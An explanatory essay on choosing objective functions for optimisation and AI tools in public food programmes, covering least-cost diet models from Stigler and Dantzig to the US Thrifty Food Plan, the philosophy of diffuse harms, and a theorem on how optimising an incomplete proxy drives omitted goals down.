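# Setting objectives for AI in public food and benefit programmes when cost competes with diffuse harms

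## How a feeding programme becomes an optimisation problem

In public food provisioning, governments and aid agencies supply food, or money to buy it, to large numbers of people under common rules. It includes school lunches, rations in refugee camps and food benefits such as the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), along with the warehouses and lorries that support them. School meals alone now reach 466 million children, almost 80 million more than four years earlier, according to the World Food Programme's *State of School Feeding Worldwide 2024*. For that many children, each extra cent per portion costs about $4.7 million per school day.

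Planners of large feeding programmes have to decide what goes into a meal, who gets it and how it travels, and they have used mathematics for parts of these decisions since the 1940s. Their oldest tool is the solver, a program that searches for the best plan for a precisely stated problem. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, relies on several. Its Optimus tool plans the contents of a food basket and the supply chain together. *UN World Food Programme*, an account of the agency's planning work, puts the total savings from that work at more than $150 million. SCOUT, a newer solver that plans where to buy food and how to deliver it, saved $6.2 million over 2024 and 2025 by the WFP's own count.

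Scoring models, by contrast, estimate something about a person or a case, such as the chance that a benefit claim contains an error. Welfare offices use these estimates to help decide whom to pay, refuse or investigate. The newest tools are language models, the systems behind chatbots. They can draft a menu or a case note directly, or turn an official's plain description of a problem into the mathematics that a solver needs. US states used AI tools for food benefits in 2026.

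There is a serious case for using such tools, because money saved on one child's lunch can buy another's. The World Food Programme (WFP) also runs a free school menu planner, SMP PLUS, which 26 countries had adopted or were adopting by 2023. When Sri Lanka defaulted on its debts and school meals came under threat, new menus from the planner cost 14 per cent less at similar nutritional value, and WFP estimated that the saving could keep 250,000 children in the programme. But that comparison covers only the menus, and whether the food children actually ate was as nutritious depends on factors that a menu planner may leave out, as a small example shows.

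### One lunch, worked through

Suppose a school can serve two dishes. A portion of porridge costs $0.20 and holds 300 kcal of energy and 2 mg of iron. A portion of bean stew costs $0.35 and holds 300 kcal and 4 mg of iron. Each child's lunch must supply at least 600 kcal and 6 mg of iron, and the school wants to spend as little as possible. With *p* portions of porridge and *s* portions of stew, the problem is:

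```
minimise     0.20p + 0.35s          (cost in dollars)
subject to   300p + 300s ≥ 600      (energy, kcal)
             2p + 4s ≥ 6            (iron, mg)
             p ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0
```

The top line is the **objective function**, the quantity the planner tells the system to make as small or as large as possible. The lines under it are **constraints**, conditions every acceptable plan must meet regardless of cost.

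Two portions of porridge would meet the energy requirement for $0.40 but provide only 4 mg of iron. Replacing one with stew keeps the energy the same, adds the missing 2 mg of iron and costs $0.15 more. The cheapest plan is therefore one portion of each, at $0.55. Three porridges or two stews would also satisfy both constraints, but would cost $0.60 and $0.70 respectively.

The swap also gives the price of iron. If the requirement rose from 6 mg to 7, the school would exchange another half portion of porridge for stew and pay 7.5 cents more. That figure is the **shadow price** of the iron constraint, the amount by which the lowest achievable cost rises when the constraint tightens by one unit. It applies only between 4 and 8 mg. Below 4 mg, iron costs nothing extra because the porridge already needed for energy contains that much. Above 8 mg, there is no porridge left to swap, so each further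 milligram requires adding stew and costs 8.75 cents.

The planner could instead drop the iron constraint and penalise any shortfall. The objective function becomes cost plus some number of cents for every milligram below 6. That number is a **weight**, which sets how much one goal counts against another inside the objective function. At 5 cents a milligram the best plan is two porridges, because the 10-cent penalty is less than the 15 cents spent on stew. At 10 cents a milligram the best plan includes stew again. The switch happens at exactly 7.5 cents, the shadow price. Unlike a constraint, which rules out any shortfall, a weight lets the plan trade iron for savings at a stated rate. An official who picks 5 cents has therefore decided that these children will get 4 mg of iron, perhaps without realising it.

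Suppose the children leave half the stew. They get 4 mg of iron and 450 kcal, but the model's totals are still 6 mg and 600 kcal. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts iron served, and the school wants iron eaten. Iron served is a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal.

An attentive planner might correct for the leftovers by entering only the stew that children eat, 150 kcal and 2 mg for the same 35 cents. The solver then drops stew and selects three bowls of porridge for $0.60. On paper, this restores the full 6 mg for five cents more, but the corrected model still doesn't account for whether a child will eat three bowls of porridge at one sitting.

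Working models have the same structure with many more rows. *Are healthy foods affordable?* (Masters, Wallingford and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form. The objective function is the sum of price times quantity over every food on a list. Energy must equal a person's requirement, and each nutrient must lie between a lower and an upper bound.

### The diet nobody recommends

In 1945 the economist George Stigler tried to find the least a moderately active man could spend in a year to get enough calories, protein, two minerals and five vitamins, choosing among 77 foods at August 1939 prices. Computers now solve this problem, but Stigler had no direct method for finding the answer. He discarded any food that a combination of others beat on every count, experimented with the rest and arrived at $39.93 a year. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) reprints his shopping list of five foods: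 wheat flour, dried navy beans, cabbage, evaporated milk and spinach. It included about a pound of flour and three-quarters of a pound of dried beans per day.

Stigler wrote, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his, which he attributed to their attention to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He still thought it useful to keep the two costs separate. This is reasonable, because a government that knows the bare nutritional minimum can see how much of its food bill pays for other things. But he gave no way to quantify those other things.

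Two years later the mathematician George Dantzig had a general method, the simplex algorithm. The plans that satisfy a set of linear constraints form a shape with flat sides, and the cheapest plan, if there is one, can always be found at a corner. The lunch above has three corners: three porridges, one of each, and two stews. The algorithm moves from corner to neighbouring corner, lowering the cost each time, and stops when no neighbour is cheaper. Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards tried it on Stigler's data in the autumn of 1947. The system had nine equations and 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 person-days to solve it. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* gives the result as $39.69 a year, 24 cents below Stigler's guess. The calculation was a success, but the diet was much the same as Stigler's, with beef liver in place of the evaporated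 milk.

Dantzig then tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s, while he was working at the RAND Corporation in California, his doctor told him to lose weight. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and changed the objective from minimising cost to maximising how full he felt. He used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water as a proxy for fullness, and entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer. His wife Anne agreed to cook whatever diet the computer produced. He described the results in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist reproduces at length.

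The first plan was odd but just about edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so its whole weight counted towards fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list. The next day's plan called for 200 bouillon cubes. He dissolved four in hot water, spat out the brine, and rang his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next plan included two pounds of bran, and after he capped that, the one after included two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Then Anne took over the menus, using a few of the computer's suggestions, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

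He was writing almost forty years after the event, and some details may be embellished. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook treatment of the same problem, gives the amount of vinegar as several litres a day and calls the truth of the story "not entirely out of the question". But the mechanism is easy to reproduce. In the book's own example, a restaurant must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes and has a cellar full of pickled cucumbers, priced low because they don't sell. The cheapest side dish that meets the requirements contains 290 grams of pickled cucumber. Planners who build school meals around surplus stock face a similar situation.

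People still repair objectives the way Dantzig patched his. Deleting vinegar removed one wrong data entry but kept the proxy that had made it matter, dry weight as a measure of fullness, so the next dense, low-calorie item was bound to be chosen. The cap on bouillon cubes responded to a real omission, the missing limit on salt, but it restricted only one salty product, so any other salty food could take its place. The cap on bran shifted the problem to molasses, which had a similar nutrient profile. Each repair ruled out only the absurd answer Dantzig had already seen, until a cook who knew what a meal was ended the sequence.

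As the doctor's reply shows, nobody had written down a limit on salt because people limit their own intake. Requirements that people meet without thinking often go unwritten, and a solver can apply only the requirements it is given.

Caps also add to the cost of a diet, and their shadow prices show how much money loosening each one slightly would save. The NEOS Guide gives an example with corn, milk and bread, limited to ten servings of each. The cheapest plan costs $3.15 and uses all ten servings of both milk and bread. Raising the bread limit slightly would save 11 cents per extra serving, and raising the milk limit slightly would save 7 cents. These amounts are the price of the variety that the limits enforce. An official under pressure to cut the budget could use them to decide which rules to loosen first, but they don't show what the rules were protecting.

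### What edible costs

One response is to add more nutritional constraints, which helps up to a point. Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, start with a diet of black beans and squash that has to meet only iron and vitamin A requirements. The cheapest version costs $2.75 a day and supplies less than half the energy an adult needs. With an energy constraint and corn flour added, the model returns a recognisable meal of corn, beans and squash for $2.48. Their full classroom version has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds, and produces familiar foods that students can imagine eating.

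Minimum requirements alone achieve much less. Bassi (1976), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, reran Stigler's exercise with 117 foods and minimums for 16 nutrients instead of nine. The seven extra requirements added $20.44 a year to the cost. The solution still had only seven foods, including well over a pound of flour a day and a little beef kidney. Bassi warned that the model ignored taste and appearance, and that cooks and eaters waste some of what they buy.

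Victor Smith of Michigan State University had by then written taste into the constraints. Locks describes the series of models in Smith's 1963 book. In the simplest, a family of three in Lansing, Michigan, could be fed on six foods for 33.6 cents per person per day at May 1955 prices. Smith then added rules in stages: cooking aids such as baking powder and mustard, foods that people eat together such as bread and butter, limits on some items and fixed amounts of others. The largest model required minimum quantities of 41 foods that at least nine in ten families in a spending survey had consumed. The resulting diet contained 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents. Meeting that standard of edibility added 18.7 cents a day, or 56 per cent, and Smith called the difference the "Stigler gap".

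Locks measured the gap again with January 1976 prices from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, and found a wider one.

| Diet | Foods chosen | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, nutrition only (1955 prices) | 6 | 33.6¢ |
| Smith, with palatability rules (1955 prices) | 62 | 52.3¢ |
| Locks, nutrition only (1976 prices) | 20 | 51.8¢ |
| Locks, with palatability rules (1976 prices) | 68 | $1.15 |

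Locks's nutrition-only diet had upper and lower limits on almost every nutrient, but it still included brown and white sugar at every meal, and chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every meal. For the palatable version, he borrowed a rule from hospital dieticians, who specify how many meals must pass before a dish can be served again. A food with a gap of eight meals can appear at most ten times in a 90-meal month. He also added a dozen other conditions, such as at least 60 servings of meat or fish, no more than four candy bars, and tartar sauce with every portion of fish. Two nutrition consultants thought the result was relatively good.

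Yet 56 of its 68 foods were at the maximum the rules allowed. The solver added as much of each cheap food as it could, then moved on to the next. It had produced the bran and molasses diets in the same way, but this time Locks had set limits beforehand, and the diet was only as varied as those limits required.

The specifications also have no very firm basis. In *The Economy Diet*, Foytik (1974) imposed 35 palatability requirements on monthly shopping lists for two Californian couples, and acknowledged that another researcher would probably have chosen a different set. His diets cost about a third as much as the "low-cost" plan drawn up by dieticians at the US Department of Agriculture, though both he and the dieticians were trying to describe cheap food that Americans would accept. This suggests that the Stigler gap reflects the modeller's judgement of what people will accept at least as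 much as it reflects the price of taste. Foytik also pointed out that the official nutrient allowances ignored losses in cooking and food left on the plate.

Taste can go into the objective function instead. Joseph Balintfy, who had built menu-planning software for hospitals, did this in *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979). He estimated how much people like a food as a function of how often and how much of it they eat, then maximised total preference within a fixed budget and a set of dietary constraints. *Linear programming techniques for the construction of palatable human diets* (1994) went further and rejected least cost as an objective for most purposes in human dietetics, on the grounds that it leads to unpalatable food. Both approaches need data on what the eaters like, which is harder to collect than prices. Least-cost methods have lasted anyway, and the US Thrifty Food Plan,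 the model diet used to set SNAP benefits, is now calculated by solving a later version of Stigler's problem.

### When a language model writes the constraints

Until recently, someone who understood the method had to write each of these models by hand, but a language model can now write one from a description in ordinary words. *SemOPT* (2026) divides the work into three linked objects: the description, a mathematical model with its variables, objective function and constraints, and the code that a solver runs. Information can be lost between the description and the model, or between the model and the code. *NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of translation, found that the share of generated models with the right objective value was consistently lower than the share that ran. Many ran without errors but gave a wrong answer, as Dantzig's model did when it produced the vinegar diet.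 *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues such mistakes, including missing constraints, constraints that are too weak and wrong ranges for a variable.

A language model makes a different kind of error when it does the optimising itself, without a solver. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) found persistent numerical and structural mistakes, and they favour pairing the model's reasoning with a deterministic check of the numbers.

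Better models will make fewer of these mistakes. But a benchmark can only compare a formulation with a reference version of the same problem, so a formulation can match the reference and still lack whatever the problem description left out. Locks argued that, with the model and the data fixed, only a mistake in one or the other can produce an unacceptable diet. That is true, but those mistakes include leaving out anything nobody thought to mention. A solver meets only the conditions it is given. With the lunch problem as stated, it will keep planning meals that contain 6 mg of iron for children who eat only 4 mg of it.

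## What a diffuse harm is and why optimisation tends to increase it

A **diffuse harm** is small or hard to detect for each person but large when added up over everyone affected. For example, a child who gets 4 mg of iron at lunch instead of 6 won't notice anything that day. Over a school year, a few such children will become anaemic, meaning their blood has too little haemoglobin to carry oxygen well. But some of their classmates will be anaemic for other reasons, and no doctor could say which cases the menu caused.

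A harm can be diffuse because it is small for each person or because it is hard to trace. An extra hour in a queue is a small harm, even though everyone waiting notices it. A case of anaemia is not a small harm to the child who has it, but it is hard to trace to the programme's menu.

A rare severe harm, by contrast, hurts a few people badly. If contaminated flour kills three children, investigators can look for the cause and the families know what they have lost. A diffuse harm also differs from a risk, which is the chance of a harm that may never happen, because a diffuse harm can be practically certain. A planner who takes iron out of a million lunches can be confident that some children will be worse off without being able to name one. A cost shifted to another budget is different again. If clinics hand out more iron tablets after the menu changes, the health ministry pays for them and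 an official there can see the bill and object, but untreated cases of iron deficiency don't appear in anyone's accounts.

A slightly less nutritious lunch is a diffuse harm if it goes on for months. A single one probably isn't, even across a million children, because bodies store iron and can cope with a day of poorer food. So it makes sense to judge the menu over a term or a year.

Waiting in the queue is also a diffuse harm, at least on average. If 50,000 households each wait an extra hour a month, they lose 600,000 hours a year, or about 300 years of full-time work. This time is easy to measure, but the agency doesn't pay for it and so has no reason to record it. The average also hides people for whom the hour is a serious harm, such as a labourer who loses a day's wages or someone too frail to stand that long, and their losses need to be counted separately.

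A ration that people find shaming is the hardest case. The shame may be intense, but it is hard to detect because people hide it. Shame probably doesn't add up the way hours do, and many people would say that a public programme shouldn't humiliate anyone, whatever the total. A constraint therefore probably suits this case better than a weight. The programme can still count one part of the harm, which is the number of people who go without the food to avoid being seen collecting it.

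### One bean from every bowl

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether losses too small to notice can amount to a harm. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) raised this question about the many people said to have suffered slight, painless effects from the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal.

The standard thought experiment is Jonathan Glover's, from 1975. A hundred villagers sit down to lunch with 100 beans each. A hundred armed bandits arrive, each eats one villager's lunch, and the villagers go hungry. The next week the bandits come back with scruples. This time each one "takes one bean from each plate", in Glover's words as Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes them, and they leave pleased to have done no harm. Their reasoning goes like this:

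1. Losing one bean makes no difference that a villager can notice.
2. A loss that the victim can't notice is no harm.
3. So a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 bowls harms nobody.
4. The same is true of every bandit, and nobody else touched the food.
5. So the raid harmed nobody.

But the bowls are as empty as they were the week before, so one of these steps must be wrong. Glover rejected step 2 and replaced it with the Principle of Divisibility, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains. Under this principle, when many acts together cause a measurable harm, each act counts as its fraction of that harm, not as zero. The bandits ate 10,000 beans, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch, as in the first raid.

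Derek Parfit built related cases in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In Harmless Torturers, as Nefsky presents it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand people each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but is in agony by the last one. Another version, retold in the New Statesman, has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, which is closer to a small cut spread across a population. In Drops of Water, which concerns a benefit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint into a cart bound for ten thousand men dying of thirst. Each pint gives each man one drop, so any one donor can argue that keeping a pint back changes nothing.

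Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms no one. On this view, the bandits' raid did harm even though no single bandit did. The difficulty is deciding which acts belong to the set. Nefsky points out that a torturer can reply that his act makes no difference and so isn't part of the set that does. Parfit proposed rules for membership but later admitted that they left out the acts he was trying to include.

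Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Glover's accounting credits each of them with an equal share of five lives, although any one of them could have gone to save somebody else and the 25 would still have been saved. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses an example like this to argue that a share of the total does not measure what one act changes.

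A menu planner avoids most of this puzzle because one decision covers every bowl. The planner alone causes the whole loss, so there is no question of who else belongs to the group. The puzzle returns when officials make a series of small cuts, or when separate offices each cut something, such as the recipes or the opening hours. If the menu shrinks by a tiny amount each year, each year's official can truthfully report that nobody could tell the new menu from the old one. Glover's principle at least gives officials a rule, which is to assign each cut its share of the total loss, even if nobody could detect the effect of that cut alone.

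### When nobody can feel the difference

A serious objection to counting imperceptible losses is that, for some harms, only how people feel matters. Kagan imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, 778 of them on, who would feel the same with 777 on. The extra switch adds current and perhaps makes nerves fire faster, but if the pain feels no worse, it is hard to see what has got worse. If each of the thousand switches adds zero harm, the total harm is also zero.

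The objection is weaker for food than for pain. Kagan grants that anyone who thinks well-being depends on more than experience can accept that some harms go unfelt. A child with an iron deficiency is worse off even without feeling tired, and a blood test can detect the deficiency. But the objection still applies to harms that consist of what people feel, such as dull food, boredom in a queue or embarrassment at the counter.

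Kagan's own reply starts with harms that have a trigger. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 prompts an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is that one more is ordered. The same arithmetic applies to a clinical cut-off. If a cheaper menu pushes one child in 100 past the cut-off for anaemia, the expected number of cases among a million children is 10,000, and the fact that 99 in 100 are unaffected is no reason to record the harm as zero. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, adds that the expected total is much the same whether many acts each do a little damage or a few do a lot.

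For felt harms, Kagan argues that there must be a trigger too. A victim asked at every setting whether they are in pain would say no at zero and yes at 1,000. If no single step changed the answer, it would still be no at 1,000, so at least one step must change how the victim feels. He also suggests that settings 66 and 67 might seem identical side by side, while only 67 feels different from zero. For the same reason, a tasting panel that compares each year's porridge with last year's may never find a difference, even if comparing it with the original recipe would reveal one at once.

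Nefsky was not convinced, and Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* sets out her replies. People's reports of their pain can change for reasons other than the pain itself, and a feeling can be different without being worse. She also thinks Kagan dismisses the sorites paradox, in which no single grain of wheat seems to turn a few grains into a heap (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sorites Paradox*, 1997). A sharp threshold also seems wrong for some goods. When a committee divides a water supply between two poor communities with equal claims, fairness requires a roughly even split, and a few drops either way don't make it less fair.

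Hedden's repair drops the appeal to what people report. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So a thousand steps between exactly equally painful states can't lead from comfort to agony. At least one step must change how painful the state is, even if the victim can't tell which. He says the same of "exactly as fair". Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, also concludes that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but warns that it may be imperceptible. Anyone who holds that only perceptible differences matter can therefore still resist the argument. Hedden has a good answer, which is that a creature with very little ability to compare its pains still suffers more from the worse one. An infant given too little food is in much the same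 position.

He leaves open the case where a decision mixes goods that people have no agreed way to weigh against each other. Each step may then be neither better nor worse than the one before, while the last is still clearly worse than the first. This could happen with menu revisions that swap a little taste for a little convenience, then a little convenience for a little variety. A planner can guard against it by comparing each new menu with the programme's original menu.

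*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky doubts expected value can resolve cases where one person has only a tiny chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a tiny one. A planner doesn't have this problem, because a planner's decision multiplies the tiny figure by a million. A better objection for planners comes from Mark Budolfson, and Hedden discusses it at length. A man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. Anyone who knows this can be almost certain that one more purchase will change nothing, so the average effect is a poor guide to the actual one. Hedden replies that shoppers rarely have such information. But a school meals office can get it. If blood tests show that nearly all the children have ample iron stores, a small cut may do no damage. The same cut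 is much worse if many of them are just above the deficiency threshold, and earlier cuts may have put them there.

### A cent per meal against a point of anaemia

Suppose a new menu saves one cent per meal for a million children over a 190-day school year. The accounts will show the $1.9 million saving exactly. Suppose the menu also raises the share of children with anaemia from 20 to 21 per cent, which is 10,000 more children. How large a study would it take to detect that increase?

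The usual approach compares a group on the old menu with a group on the new one. The researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance, known as the study's power, of detecting a real change. The number of children needed in each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) / (0.21 − 0.20)²
  ≈ 25,600
```

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the two groups would vary by chance alone. The formula divides by the square of the difference the researchers are looking for, so halving that difference quadruples the sample. Detecting an increase of half a point, or 5,000 children, would take about 101,000 in each group.

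Those figures are optimistic because they hold only if children's results are independent, and children at the same school eat the same lunch and have other things in common. With 50 children tested per school and a correlation of just 0.02 between schoolmates, the required sample roughly doubles, even if schools switch in random order.

A more typical study might test 1,000 children in each group and would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the extra anaemia. The saving can be calculated without a study, but the study of the harm would probably find "no significant difference", which an official could easily read as no harm and enter as zero.

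Comparing the two numbers is still worthwhile. The programme saves $190 for every additional case. A ministry might think that a good trade or a terrible one, but it can only debate the question if somebody estimates the 10,000 cases, from a trial or, failing that, from what doctors already know about iron and anaemia.

Repeated cuts can add up to a large harm that is hard to detect from one year to the next but easier to detect against the original menu. Suppose a programme cuts its menu every year for ten years, and each cut raises the share of children with anaemia by one percentage point, from 20 to 30 per cent in total. Detecting each yearly increase would take more than 25,000 children per group, so most programmes would miss them all. Comparing the tenth menu with the original would take only about 290 children per group. But much else changes in ten years, so some schools would have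 to stay on the original menu throughout to isolate the effect of the cuts.

### What happens to goals left out of the objective

If errors in a plan were random, they would sometimes help the omitted goals and sometimes hurt them, but optimisation removes that randomness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this leads to bad outcomes.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person hands the job to a machine (the "robot") but can describe only some of the attributes to it. The robot's only connection to what the person wants is its score on those attributes, which it keeps improving until the score is as high as possible.

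The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The same arithmetic works for a school meals programme whose objective counts savings and nutrients served but leaves out the time families spend and acceptability, which means whether children will eat the food. The starting values here are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

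| Stage | Savings | Nutrients served | Acceptability | Families' time | Counted score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Finish | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The counted score rises all the way down the table. True welfare rises with it for the first half, then falls, and ends below where it began. The trade-off is worst at the last step, where the counted score rises by 0.14 and the things nobody counted fall by two units. An official watching only the counted score would see steady progress with slightly diminishing returns.

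Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the optimisation process converges, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

Under their main theorem, optimising the proxy will drive welfare down to or below any chosen level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that, for every level of welfare, the feasible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in each attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough for the theorem to apply. The proof starts from the best proxy score the robot could reach while keeping welfare above the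 chosen level. From there, the robot can still raise a counted attribute by cutting the omitted one further, so the highest proxy score must occur in a state where welfare is at or below that level. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind they consider, however the robot searches.

Diffuse harms are easy to leave out of an objective because they are harder to measure than savings. Savings appear in the accounts, while measuring a one-percentage-point change in the anaemia rate takes tens of thousands of blood tests. A benefits office under pressure to lower its payment error rate (the US measure of over- and underpaid food benefits as a share of benefits paid) has a similar problem if nobody counts the applicants who give up.

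The model's assumptions only partly fit a real food programme. Complete optimisation describes a menu solver better than most software, since a solver finds the plan that scores best on its stated objective. Diminishing returns are also plausible. But the model assumes that every attribute competes for resources, and sometimes they don't. A vegetable in season can be both cheaper and better liked. Many existing menus also have slack, as Sri Lanka's cheaper school menus suggest. Such programmes may be in the top half of the table, where optimising the proxy does good.

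The model assumes that an omitted attribute can fall very far, and of its assumptions this one varies most in how well it fits different programmes. For a school lunch, about the worst outcome is that it goes uneaten, and a child who leaves it may eat at home. Refugees who depend on a ration for nearly all their food have no such fallback, so the same incomplete objective is more dangerous in a refugee camp than in a school canteen. The model also assumes a single person with settled preferences, and no ministry has such a person.

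Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to forbid the robot from changing any omitted attribute. Every gain in the proxy is then a true gain, because nothing else changes. This is difficult because someone has to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. A meals office could do a rough version of this by requiring plate waste and waiting times to stay the same, but that would protect only those two.

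The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each review, the person works out which attributes would add the most welfare per unit of resources and tells the robot to pursue those. At the start of the table, those are savings and nutrients, each worth seven times as much at the margin as acceptability. By midway, following that objective has made all four attributes equal at the margin, so the objective is no longer right and the robot should stop. Welfare is guaranteed to improve only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to how often the objective is reviewed. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe instruction is to switch off immediately.

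They also prove that combining the remedies leads to the best attainable outcome. At each review, the person lets the robot trade between the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and freezes the rest. This requires regular information about the omitted attributes. The planner also has to slow the solver down, for example by letting each revision change only two dishes and then checking what people leave on their plates.

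## Habit as a stand-in for acceptability: the US Thrifty Food Plan

The easiest way to guess whether people will eat a planned diet is to look at what they already eat. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) built its Thrifty Food Plan on this idea. An optimisation model finds a diet that meets nutritional standards, stays within a cost limit and is as close as possible to what Americans report eating. The cost of that diet for a family of four becomes the maximum SNAP benefit. *Thrifty Food Plan* (2022), an audit by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that this cost was $939.90 a month in June 2022. A family of four with no net income could receive that amount from October.

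SNAP had about 42 million participants in fiscal year 2024. Congress cut the programme in July 2025, and Warren (2026), a Democratic senator opposed to the cuts, says more than five million people have lost benefits since then. In 2019, 36 per cent of SNAP households received the maximum benefit, which was in effect their entire food budget. Other households get less, depending on their income, but the plan also sets the starting point for their benefits.

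Households can spend SNAP benefits on almost any food, so nobody has to eat the Thrifty Food Plan. This makes a mistake about acceptability harder to spot than in a school. If children reject a school lunch, staff can weigh the leftovers, but a family that won't or can't eat the diet behind its benefit buys more expensive food and runs out of money earlier in the month.

### How the model measures habit

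USDA turned Stigler's problem round, making cost a constraint and putting habit in the objective function. Babb, Knudsen and Robeson (2019), in *A critique of the objective function*, describe the version behind the 2006 plan, which divides food into 58 groups:

```
minimise     Σ Wi (ln Ti − ln Xi)²       (distance from current diet)

subject to   Σ Ci Xi ≤ B                 (cost limit)
             Lj ≤ Σ Nij Xi ≤ Uj          (19 nutrients)
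             Lk ≤ Σ Eik Xi ≤ Uk          (8 limits on energy)
             Lm ≤ Σ Pim Xi ≤ Um          (13 food-group rules)
             Xi ≥ 0
```

*Ti* is the amount of food *i* that people of a given age and sex eat now, and *Xi* is the amount in the plan. The weight *Wi* is that food's share of current food spending, *Ci* is its price, and *B* is the cost limit. *N*, *E* and *P* convert amounts of food into nutrients, energy and food-group servings, and each *L* is a lower bound and each *U* an upper bound. The objective function is zero when the plan matches the current diet, and it grows as the two diverge.

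The earlier formula used logarithms, so it compared amounts by ratio and penalised halving a food as much as doubling it. In 2021 USDA replaced the logarithms with squared differences, *Wi*(*Xi* − *Ti*)². Suppose women currently eat 100 grams of some food a day. The table shows the penalty for changing that amount under each formula. Amounts are in hundreds of grams, and the penalties are not yet multiplied by the weight *Wi*.

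| Amount in the plan | Squared logarithms (2006) | Squared differences (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 100 g | 0 | 0 |
| 50 g | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1 g | 21.2 | 0.98 |
| 0 g | infinite | 1.00 |

Because of the infinite penalty in the bottom row, the older model could not leave any food out of anyone's diet, so its solution for infants included some coffee and tea. Foods that a group did not currently eat were also a problem because zero has no logarithm, and USDA's analysts had to adjust such figures before or after the calculation.

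It isn't clear why USDA used logarithms. Babb and colleagues found two explanations. One is that USDA wanted to penalise cutting a familiar food more heavily than increasing it. The other came from Peter Basiotis, who supervised the 2006 plan. He said the logarithms put the quantities on a similar scale, because the solver might fail if it had to handle heavy liquids and light solids in grams. A 2006 review by USDA's own Economic Research Service concluded that the function was "not accomplishing what it was specified to do".

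The ban on zeros did not keep familiar foods in the diet either, since a trace of each was enough to satisfy it. For women aged 20 to 50, the 2006 formula put 33 of the 58 food groups below one gram a day, compared with only four in the women's actual diets.

### Three other formulas and the same milk

Babb and colleagues kept the 2006 constraints and tried three other objective functions. They minimised the squared difference between current and planned amounts, then the absolute difference, then the absolute difference as a proportion of the current amount, using the same spending weights each time.

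In the proportional version, the weight on each food is its share of current spending, so the current amount cancels out. This leaves the dollar value of every increase and decrease, divided by the current food bill. An official could explain that to a legislature more easily than a sum of squared logarithms.

To compare the results, they calculated the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the planned and current amounts of each food. For women aged 20 to 50, it was 144 grams for USDA's formula and 129 grams for each of the alternatives. The alternatives also had smaller errors in the other five groups they examined. But this test measures gaps in grams, which favours formulas that measure gaps in grams or dollars over one that uses ratios. The results show that the logarithms did a poor job of keeping quantities close to current ones, but not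 that people would prefer the alternative diets.

For milk, the choice of formula made little difference. Women in this age group drank about 134 grams a day. USDA's formula allotted them 715 grams, nearly three cups, and the alternatives allotted between 669 and 684. Babb and colleagues attribute the large amount to milk's added vitamins and minerals and its low, subsidised price. This diet is unsuitable for people with lactose intolerance. They can spend the benefit on other food, but its amount still depends on the price of milk.

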